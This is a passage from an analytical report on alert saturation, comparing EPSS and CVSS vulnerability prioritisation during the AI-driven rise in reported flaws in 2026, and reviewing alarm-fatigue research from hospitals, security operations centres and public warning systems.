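The 82% figure comes from FIRST and is reported in SecPod's *What is EPSS*, along with FIRST's less favorable figure that 96% of the effort goes to flaws nobody exploits. The row for critical flaws comes from Empirical Security, the company that trains and runs EPSS, and its result of 2.8 is close to the value implied by Heaton's data. In the early comparison in SecPod's *Understanding EPSS*, EPSS caught about as many exploited flaws as a CVSS rule with less than a fifth of the work.

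EPSS looks far better in these older figures, but most of them come from people who build or sell such tools. The last four rows are from Martinuz and Ceravolo of the University of Milan, who ran a stricter test. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, so that neither method could benefit from hindsight. Then they took the top 5% of flaws under each method and counted how many of those CISA added to its exploited list over the next 180 days.

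EPSS caught 16 of the 40 flaws from 2025, and CVSS caught 5. Of the 11 flaws from the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 and CVSS caught 4. Eleven cases are too few to show which method is better, and ties make the CVSS result even less reliable.

#### How ties decide what gets fixed

In the early 2026 group, a team had room for 758 flaws. Of these places, 169 went to flaws that scored above 9.8 on CVSS, which left 589 for the 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these in order of publication, and the last place went to a flaw published on February 11. A flaw with the same score published on March 11 was left out, and CISA later added it to its list of exploited flaws. CVSS could have caught from one to five of the 11, depending on how a team broke the tie. Choosing at random among the tied flaws would have caught 2.6 on average.

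This is the same first-come, first-served order that a queue falls back on when every item is urgent. In the 2025 group, publication date determined 1,678 of the 1,919 places. But even if every tie had been broken in CVSS's favor, its total for 2025 would have risen to only nine, so EPSS was clearly better for that year.

Scores can also depend on who assigns them. One flaw published in December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider seven days later, and both methods selected it. By day 30 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had given it 8.8, which dropped it from the CVSS list. Its EPSS score had meanwhile risen from 0.035 to 0.638, and in March CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

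#### What counts as exploited

In the Milan test, a team following EPSS would have looked at 120 flaws from 2025 for every one that CISA later listed. The EPSS version 2 figures suggest that more than four in ten flagged flaws had been exploited, or fewer than three flaws for each hit. Most of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a hit. Empirical Security trains its models on more than 19,000 exploited flaws, about eleven times as many as the 1,733 in Heaton's analysis. The Milan researchers also left out every flaw that CISA had already listed by day 30. Efficiency claims are therefore hard to compare between studies. The last column of the table is somewhat safer to compare because it measures each rule against chance in its own data.

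EPSS users can choose a probability threshold too, but they must trade missed flaws against extra patching. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) calculated that fixing everything with at least a 10% chance of exploitation would miss half of CISA's list, while lowering the threshold to 0.1% would mean patching nearly a quarter of the year's flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that the amount of work required at a given threshold also changed when version 4 replaced version 3. Patching a fixed share of flaws, such as the top 5%, avoids that problem but can hide a general rise in danger.

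### What AI changed in 2026

Cornelißen reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 flaws for 2026 by the morning of November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Other counts passed 100,000 that month, including those in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026). The pace also picked up during the year. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock shows 57,883 flaws in the first eight months, about 7,200 a month. If its count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, the rate since then has been more than twice as high.

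AI explains much of the rise but not all of it. Zero Day Clock points out that the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue entries, so the register would have grown anyway. Many researchers and companies now scan code with AI tools, and no single laboratory caused the rise. The security company VulnCheck attributed only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic's flaw-finding programme, Glasswing.

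A new AI model often has a higher risk level than the last, but the average software flaw does not seem to have become more severe, even though there are more flaws. The share of flaws tied at a score of 9.8 was 9.8% in the 2025 group and 9.5% in early 2026. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high and critical flaws from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest month before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. If 9.5% of the year's 100,000 flaws are tied at 9.8, about 30 a day receive that score. AI has therefore added overload to a label that was already saturated.

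#### The National Vulnerability Database

The NVD used to add its own CVSS score to flaws that others had reported and often scored. In April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced that it would no longer routinely add a score when the organisation issuing the entry had supplied one. Flaws on CISA's exploited list already had priority. Some records, such as NVD's *CVE-2026-6249*, now carry a notice that the entry "is not being prioritized for NVD enrichment efforts due to resource or other concerns". That entry is the website flaw scored 8.7, so a high severity rating doesn't guarantee that the NVD will assess a flaw itself.

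Outside scores were common before the announcement. They made up about 65% of the CVSS scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used for early 2026, and without them CVSS would have caught none of the 11 exploited flaws, so relying on them is better than having no scores. But as the NVD steps back, a reader is less likely to find an independent score to compare with the software maker's, and the maker may judge the flaws differently from the people who run the software.

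#### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The curl project's early trouble with AI was false alarms. In an October talk, Stenberg (2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*) described later reports as technically correct and well presented, but often wrong about whether a bug matters for security. AI is "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". Several people also run the same tools and report the same flaw. Fixing a flaw is usually quick, but each report takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

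The cost has moved from finding flaws to reviewing the reports. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, about 1,000 of them rated high. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

On October 26, curl changed its rules to deal with this. Reporters must now post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, and only high and critical ones go through the private channel. According to Cornelißen, more than 90% of reports in recent years were rated below high, so the change removes most of the small private team's work and lets other people help. But attackers can read the public reports too. The rule relies on their being unable to do much with a minor flaw before somebody fixes it, and a serious flaw that its finder underrates will be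 public from the start.

Severity is the right score to use here because the curl team has to decide how much harm secrecy would prevent, which depends on how bad the flaw is. Curl's severity levels also still separate its reports. Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious, so the top levels haven't filled up.

Large companies have the same problem, despite having more staff. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) summarises a talk about Microsoft, where reports had increased tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and then fell to 24%. That still leaves about 2,400 empty reports a month. Each takes an engineer at least an hour to disprove, so Microsoft needs the equivalent of about 15 full-time engineers for these reports alone. Ellis, who helped build such queues at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, says their designers aimed never to miss a real flaw.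 In practice, a skilled person has to check every plausible report, and plausible reports have become very easy to write.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. The press called the pair PHP2Shell. PHP's own rating was 9.2, and the security firm watchTowr's was 10.0, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

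*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before the fixes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions within a day of it. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attempt succeed by October 22. A senior German official said attackers had moved more slowly than the planners of the release had expected.

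SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, five days after the fixes, decoy servers run by a Dutch laboratory had recorded over 50,000 attempts from more than 600 addresses. Another researcher had seen 35 successful attacks, all on decoys designed to be easy to exploit. The article also notes that Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. OffSeq also lists confirmed attacks on firewall management servers but considers mass exploitation difficult.

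The 9.2 rating reasonably described what a successful attack would do, but it was a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed, and it didn't make the flaws stand out. Thousands of flaws a year score 9.8, so a team fixing flaws strictly in order of score could have left PHP until later, though the comparison is rough because the 9.2 used a newer version of CVSS. People rushed to fix PHP because so many internet-facing servers run it, and CVSS base scores don't include the number of installations.

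CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities was no help on the first day, because CISA had not yet seen any exploitation. Whether a prediction of exploitation looked right would have depended on whether it covered attempts or only successful break-ins. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws on an enormous scale within hours, but the known damage from break-ins was small and took about a week to come to light.

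In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, because many organisations had installed the fixes or gone offline before attackers had a reliable method, and nobody can say how many of them would otherwise have become victims. The security firm Suzu Labs stressed how few attacks had worked but still advised everyone to patch. With so many servers at stake, a modest chance of mass break-ins justified that advice.

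### Does EPSS still predict attacks?

EPSS's training data comes from years when writing a working exploit took skill and time. Attackers concentrated on flaws that were worth the effort, and published exploit code was a useful warning because most flaws had none. AI may have changed both patterns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has built working exploits for hundreds of Linux flaws, so a flaw with a working exploit no longer stands out as much. If exploits became equally easy to write for every flaw, attackers might still prefer the same targets. But AI probably reduces the work most for flaws that used to be too laborious to exploit, and this uneven rise in capability could reorder the ranking.

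The evidence so far suggests that the ranking still works, at least up to mid-2026. Empirical Security tested EPSS version 4, from March 2025, on data from May 4, 2026. Version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. If easier exploit development had made the model useless, it would have scored far lower. Version 5, released in June, scored 0.633 on the same data. Some of that gain could be because version 4 had become outdated, but the company also improved its methods, including how it recognises worrying exploit code. It gives no earlier score for version 4 that would show whether its performance had declined.

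The Milan test is independent and weakly supports the same conclusion. Its early 2026 flaws came out before most of the surge, but the researchers followed CISA's list until late October, when attackers had much better AI models. EPSS's top 5% included three of the 11 flaws that were added to the list. A random 5% would include at least three only about 1.5% of the time.

Attackers also don't seem to have started using every flaw they can. According to VulnCheck figures in Cornelißen's article, about 1.4% of flaws were exploited, a share that has stayed stable while the total doubled. If AI had removed the main obstacle to attacks, that share should have risen. However, Zero Day Clock refuses to calculate this share because, it says, new rules for issuing entries inflate the number of published flaws but not the number exploited. The number of exploited flaws has certainly grown, and the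 stable share could hide a real increase in attackers' willingness to use them.

The speed of exploitation is a more serious weakness. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Many flaws are exploited much sooner. Of the 44 early 2026 flaws in the Milan data that reached CISA's list within about seven months, 27 were on it within a week of publication. The 30-day test excludes these 27, so its results cover only the slower minority.

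EPSS scores often rise too late for flaws that attackers exploit quickly. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* followed 22 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that their scores moved 121 times as much after the listing as before it. Nucleus sells vulnerability-management software and studied only 18% of the period's listings, but SCADA StrangeLove gives an example of the same delay. The EPSS score for a flaw called MongoBleed was still close to zero when attackers were already exploiting it and CISA had listed it. The blog argues that EPSS is good at recognising large-scale attacks and much worse at spotting quiet, targeted ones. For those, a team has to rely on knowing which of its own systems are exposed.

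Replacing EPSS with a general AI model doesn't look promising yet. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* reports that language models did worse than EPSS at estimating the chance of exploitation for 50,000 flaws. Their estimates also clustered around certain values and skewed high, which would recreate the crowding that teams adopted EPSS to escape. The company has an interest in that result, and newer models may do better.

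Nobody has yet independently tested version 5 on flaws published since the surge. A test of flaws from October 2026 using the Milan method can't finish before the end of May 2027, because the method requires 30 days for the scores to settle and another 180 to see what attackers do.

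## How people respond when most items raise an alarm

A security team can recompute its ranking every day, but people still have to act on the items at the top. Researchers have studied for decades how people in hospitals, cockpits and security centres respond to frequent alarms. They call the usual result alarm fatigue, which means that people respond more slowly, less often or less well after exposure to many alarms.

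One explanation is disbelief, meaning people stop trusting alarms that have often been false. Another is overload, meaning they get more alarms than they can handle, whether true or false.

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 events on a computer network, and one of them is an attack. It catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, so it raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, calls this rarity of real attacks a primary driver of alert fatigue. Now suppose half the events are attacks. The same detector raises 5,000 alarms, and 99% of them are true. People who ignored alarms because most were false should start responding again, but they have about fifty times as many to handle. A general rise in danger resembles this second case, so we should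 expect people to struggle because they have too many alarms, not because they disbelieve them.

### False alarms and disbelief

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Of the 2.56 million alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. A single patient, whose heart gave a weak signal on most of the leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

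Many of the true alarms were also of little use. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, 168 times. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. A nurse could have believed the other 156 alarms and still ignored them, because there was nothing to treat.

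Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. They do describe a 2010 death at another hospital, where monitors repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports the classic experiment. The researchers gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest tended to respond to every alarm or to none.

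Matching is a poor strategy if a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. When three in four alarms are true, someone who responds to three in four at random misses a quarter of the real emergencies. But if people match, their disbelief should fade as alarms become more accurate. If the pattern continued beyond 75%, people would respond to about 95% of alarms when 95% were true, provided they had time.

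Other researchers have asked how accurate an automated aid must be to help at all. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined earlier experiments and estimated that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US aviation regulator, using 12 studies, and put the threshold at 65%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide for a design rule.

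Neither figure helps much in detecting saturation. In these studies, an aid is also "right" when it stays silent and nothing is wrong, and Rein and colleagues found no dependable link between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped. An aid that flags every item in a uniformly dangerous population is right every time, even though its flags have saturated.

### Overload when the alarms may be true

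Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians' record system showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Many were presumably correct, though there were too many for the researchers to check. The typical clinician accepted about one in five. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit.

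That drop is steep enough to cancel out the benefit of extra reminders. If each reminder multiplies the acceptance rate by 0.7, a clinician who sees n reminders accepts a number proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ. This peaks at about three reminders, close to the median of 3.2 that these clinicians received per visit, and a fourth would reduce the total accepted by about 7%. The calculation is only suggestive, because the 30% drop comes from comparing different clinicians, not from testing the effect of adding reminders.

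The study tested overload against desensitisation, the idea that people get used to an alert and notice it less, though it is often taken as a test of disbelief against overload. Acceptance declined over time for only one of six new reminders. This was the flu vaccination reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Disbelief may still have played a part. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, and the researchers treated such repeats as similar to false alarms.

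Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. The number of reminders per visit seems to have mattered more than total workload. Other research is less consistent. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. They also cite a study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation.

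Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2025 survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey was small and relied on self-reports. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant reported no fatigue from a system with poor alerts because "we don't rely on those alerts". In a fatigue survey, that answer would look like a good result, although the alerts were no longer useful.

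#### Analysts in security centres

Analysts in a company's security operations centre check alerts about possible attacks on its networks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a centre that received about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The centre's records contained 227 reports of true attacks over two decades.

Some of the other alerts correctly reported real attempts that failed. Analysts also distinguish false alarms from benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly report something the organisation has decided to accept, such as an outdated program. Benign triggers take up time even though the detector has made no mistake.

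In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their workplace and asked which ones indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely justify their answers correctly. That may be good enough for sorting a queue, but it is a weakness when someone else has to check the decision. The researchers did not vary the number of alarms, so the study does not show how far accuracy would fall if there were many more.

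### How common danger changes a reviewer's judgement

People also judge individual items differently when real targets are common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In such results, psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes". Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion changed with the frequency of targets while sensitivity stayed the same.

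Suppose the evidence from harmless items is normally distributed around 0 and the evidence from dangerous ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who calls items dangerous above 1.5 catches 69% of the dangerous items and wrongly flags 7% of the harmless ones. An observer who uses 0.5 instead catches 93% but wrongly flags 31%. Both observers tell the items apart equally well. To make as few errors as possible, an observer should use the stricter criterion when 27% of items are dangerous and the looser one when 73% are.

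*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller than estimated, because the smaller studies reported larger effects. The comparisons were between rare targets (1–30%) and moderately common ones (40–60%), so the result doesn't cover a population in which nearly everything is dangerous.

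If the pattern extends that far, reviewers will miss fewer dangerous items after a general rise but will also call more harmless ones dangerous. Their judgements would then cluster near the top, as the scores did. Practice with real threats might help, though. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people trained on alarms that were 52% true later caught more threats and made fewer mistakes than people trained on alarms that were 12% true.

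The direction of the shift also depends on whether people find out if they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers got feedback after every image. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that without such feedback the effect can reverse, so that people apply a looser standard when targets are rare. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more inclined to diagnose a fracture when fractures were common, but novices were more inclined to when fractures were rare. A reviewer who seldom gets feedback might therefore begin to call only the worst items dangerous as dangerous items become more common.

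### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

The closest real case to a general rise comes from American hospitals in early 2020. Many of them used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) calculated how many alerts the model produced before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They kept the alert threshold at a score of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

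| Time from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but alerts rose by 43%. Anyone planning staffing by the number of patients would have expected fewer alerts.

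The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The actual share was 21%, so at least 410 alerts a day had another cause. The weekly figures fit this. At first the number of patients fell while the number of alerts hardly changed. From the second week to the fifth, the number of patients fell by only 5% while alerts rose by 44%.

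The remaining patients may have been sicker, or the model may have misclassified COVID-19 as the kind of sepsis it was trained on. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they can't say how much each contributed. They stress that accurate alerts can also be disruptive when staff are short. A correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines mainly for bacterial infections.

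At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The timing matched the rise in alerts, which is good evidence that the nurses were describing a real increase, but it doesn't show whether they were reacting to the number of alerts, to errors or to both. The study did not record response times or missed cases.

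Switching off the alerts stopped them for every patient, including any whom an alert would have helped, but it is unclear how much benefit was lost. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death when an alert system was in use. But those systems were in emergency departments and mostly differed from Epic's, and other changes in care could explain some of the difference. Wong and colleagues wrote that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably. Michigan could also have kept some alerts by raising the threshold, but this would have worked only if the score still ranked the sickest patients highest.

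### A terror alert that never came down

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded terror alert system for the public. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow. From early 2004 it stayed at yellow, and officials raised the level only for particular places or industries. Commercial flights were at orange from August 2006 until the system ended.

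A person who checked the national level every morning after early 2004 would have learned nothing new, and "elevated" didn't tell anyone what to do differently. Disbelief and overload don't fully explain these problems, because the public couldn't check whether the warning was false and had only one national level to follow. The warning may even have been correct, since the threat could well have been higher than before 2001 for the whole period.

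Officials had little reason to lower the level from yellow. If they moved to blue and an attack followed, people would blame them, whereas staying at yellow had almost no downside for them. In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that describe a specific threat and expire on a set date unless officials extend them. An alert can therefore lapse while the threat remains. The new alerts also did not cover general dangers with no known plot, so in 2015 the department added a separate bulletin for those.

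### What reduces the number of alarms, and at what cost

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. One of Drew and colleagues' patients had a persistent irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the hospital's alarm limit was 130. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for high heart rate and nearly as many for the irregular rhythm, and the patient averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days. The researchers suggest a limit of 150 for this patient, which would presumably have prevented most of the heart-rate alarms. However, nobody would then get an alarm if the rate rose from 135 to 149. As in the Dutch cancer screening programme, a higher threshold harms the cases that fall between the old value and the new one.

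A delay makes the monitor wait to see whether a problem persists before sounding an alarm. In the cardiac unit, 91% of 6,196 alarms about one part of the heart signal ended within a minute, so a one-minute delay would have prevented them. For ventricular tachycardia, a 30-second delay would have silenced 156 of the 168 true alarms, but the other 12 were all life-threatening, and staff would have heard about each of them half a minute late. These are calculations from recorded alarms, and Drew and colleagues did not test a delay on patients.

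Another way to reduce the number of alarms is to group repeats. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules in security centres, found that rules with no limit on repeated alerts caused significantly more work. The researchers then showed at one centre that better-designed rules could reduce the workload without losing coverage. In medicine, about a quarter of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' data were repeats, so grouping could remove many of them. But clinicians accepted about 12% of the later appearances of reminders they had first dismissed, and a system that showed each reminder only once would lose those acceptances.

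Organisations can also limit how many messages they send, though somebody still has to choose which ones to leave out. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. This trial is the strongest evidence here that volume itself does harm, but it measured memory, not action. A limit for each item may not be enough. Wong and colleagues counted no more than one alert per patient per day, and the total still rose by 43%. A limit on the total would have held the number steady, but it would also have hidden the rise from anyone who watched only the alerts.

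Another hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The share they accepted doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this does not necessarily mean that they paid more attention. If they had accepted 7 alerts in 100 and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, the acceptance rate would double without any change in behaviour. A better test is whether staff respond faster or more accurately to the remaining alerts.

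*Dealing with information overload*, a review, describes a test of an automated filter adapted for hospitals from a military surveillance system. Nurses using it responded three times faster to clinically relevant alarms and did no worse on their other tasks. The reviewers call this initial evidence. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, likewise says that machine-learning filters have shown feasibility in single-site studies.

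The harm from a filter is hard to see because staff never look at what it removes. Its mistakes can also last. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how exceptions added to security rules to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. An exception that was reasonable when it was written can later hide a real attack. Reviewing a random sample of the discarded alarms would catch some of these errors, but it would use up part of the time the filter saved.

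Filters for false alarms also do little after a general rise. In the earlier example, where 99% of 5,000 alarms were true, a perfect filter would remove 50 and leave 4,950. The remedies that still work on true alarms are merging those with a common cause, putting the most urgent first, and hiring more people.

### People who handle AI risk warnings

There seems to be no published study of alarm fatigue among people who handle warnings about AI models, and it's unclear which of these findings apply to them. Some of them check alerts from automated monitors of model behavior and user requests. Their work resembles that of security analysts, so it's reasonable to expect overload when alerts multiply. But nobody outside the companies knows how many alerts each person receives, what share are true, or how often a tired reviewer dismisses a true one.

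People who decide whether to release a model read a few long reports, so seeing the same High rating for every new model is more likely to be a problem for them than a flood of alarms. The nearest evidence again comes from Ancker and colleagues, who found that once clinicians had dismissed a reminder, they dismissed 88% of its later appearances for the same patient. A reviewer who has approved one model rated High without incident might approve the next more easily. However, a company's decision about a model involves many people and weeks of testing, whereas a clinician can dismiss a reminder with a click.

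Reviewers of AI models also get little feedback. If a model they approved causes no visible harm, they may have judged it correctly, or the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. We can't tell from the research on search tasks whether reviewers would become too quick or too slow to see danger. Companies could find out by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviews and recording how accuracy and response time change as warnings increase.

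## When a ranking stays informative after a general rise

When nearly every alarm is true, a reviewer can still start at the top of a sorted list and work down. This helps only if the most dangerous items remain near the top after the rise and their scores still differ.

### What preserves an order and what breaks it

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a score ranks items. The curve plots the share of dangerous items flagged at each threshold against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous item outranks a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. It equals the C statistic that Nguyen used for emergency triage. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

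The AUC depends only on which item in each pair scores higher, so applying the same strictly increasing function to every score does not change the AUC. Such a function keeps the scores in the same order. Examples include adding 20 to every score and squaring scores that are all positive.

In the table below, D and E are dangerous and the original scores rank all five items perfectly.

| Item | Original score | Even rise of 20 | Original squared, divided by 100 | Uneven rise | Even rise of 60, maximum 100 |
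|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | 30 | 50 | 9 | 40 | 90 |
| B, harmless | 40 | 60 | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| C, harmless | 50 | 70 | 25 | 65 | 100 |
| D, dangerous | 60 | 80 | 36 | 70 | 100 |
| E, dangerous | 70 | 90 | 49 | 80 | 100 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In the uneven rise, B gains 35 points and overtakes D, which puts one of the six dangerous-harmless pairs in the wrong order. This assumes that B is still harmless and gained its points some other way, such as from leaked test answers. If B had become more dangerous than D, the new order would be right and the old list would be out of date.

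A lower-ranked item overtakes a higher-ranked one only if its extra gain exceeds the original gap between them. B started 20 points behind D and overtook it by gaining 25 points more than D did. If B had started 30 points behind, it would have stayed below D. Because large gaps are harder to close, a ranking's broad order usually lasts longer than its exact positions.

The ceiling in the last column causes a different problem by creating ties. Without it, B, C, D and E would have scored 100, 110, 120 and 130, but with it they all score 100. A ceiling alone can't reverse the order of two items, but a team with time for only two of these four now has to choose them by some other rule.

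When OpenAI replaced ExploitBench's flaws with newer ones, all three GPT-6 models did far worse but kept the same order, with Astra first, Sol second and Luna last. The old scores greatly overstated how often the models would succeed against new flaws, but still predicted how they would rank.

### Why small differences disappear near the maximum

Scores don't have to reach the maximum to become hard to rank. Suppose a model has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly, and its answers are independent. Each answer counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of p(1 − p), so the model's average score has a variance of

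p(1 − p) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this, and it measures the typical distance between a model's score and the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. On a 100-question test, it is 5 points for a model at 50% and 1.7 points for one at 97%. Scores near the top are therefore less noisy, but the differences between models shrink faster than the noise.

Test designers often measure ability by the odds of a correct answer. Improving from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. Improving from 97% to 98% raises them from about 32 to 49, also a factor of about 1.5, so both improvements represent about the same gain in ability.

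| | 50% and 60% | 97% and 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in score | 10 points | 1 point |
| Standard error of the difference, 100 questions | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Difference divided by its standard error | 1.43 | 0.45 |
| Chance that the better model scores higher (ties count as half) | about 92% | about 67% |
| Questions needed for a difference of 1.96 standard errors | about 190 | about 1,870 |

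The gap is about three times harder to detect near the top. Making up for this takes about ten times as many questions, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions.

The same factor of ten appears in the standard formula for how much information a question gives about ability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives this formula as a²F(1 − F), where F is the chance of a correct answer and a is how sharply the question separates strong performers from weak ones. The value is highest when F is 50%, and about a tenth as high when F is 97.5%. Replacing easy questions with harder ones therefore takes much less work than writing ten times as many easy ones. Another option is to build one scale from many tests of different difficulty.

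Better AI can also make a test of people less informative. If a candidate who lacks a skill can pass a question half the time by letting an AI do the work, the question gives only a third as much information as before about candidates whose ability matches its difficulty, so an employer would need three such questions to learn as much as it once did from one.

All these calculations assume the answer key is right. If the key is wrong on one question out of 100, that error is as large as the difference between 97% and 98%.

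### Clinical scores that kept their order

Hospitals can check risk scores against patient outcomes, so they have the best evidence on how a score can still rank patients well after its stated risks become less accurate. Davis and colleagues (2017) followed models that predict kidney injury and found that their calibration drifted while their discrimination held. A doctor could still have used such a model to decide whom to see first, but the cutoff in a rule such as "treat everyone above 10%" would gradually have corresponded to a different actual risk.

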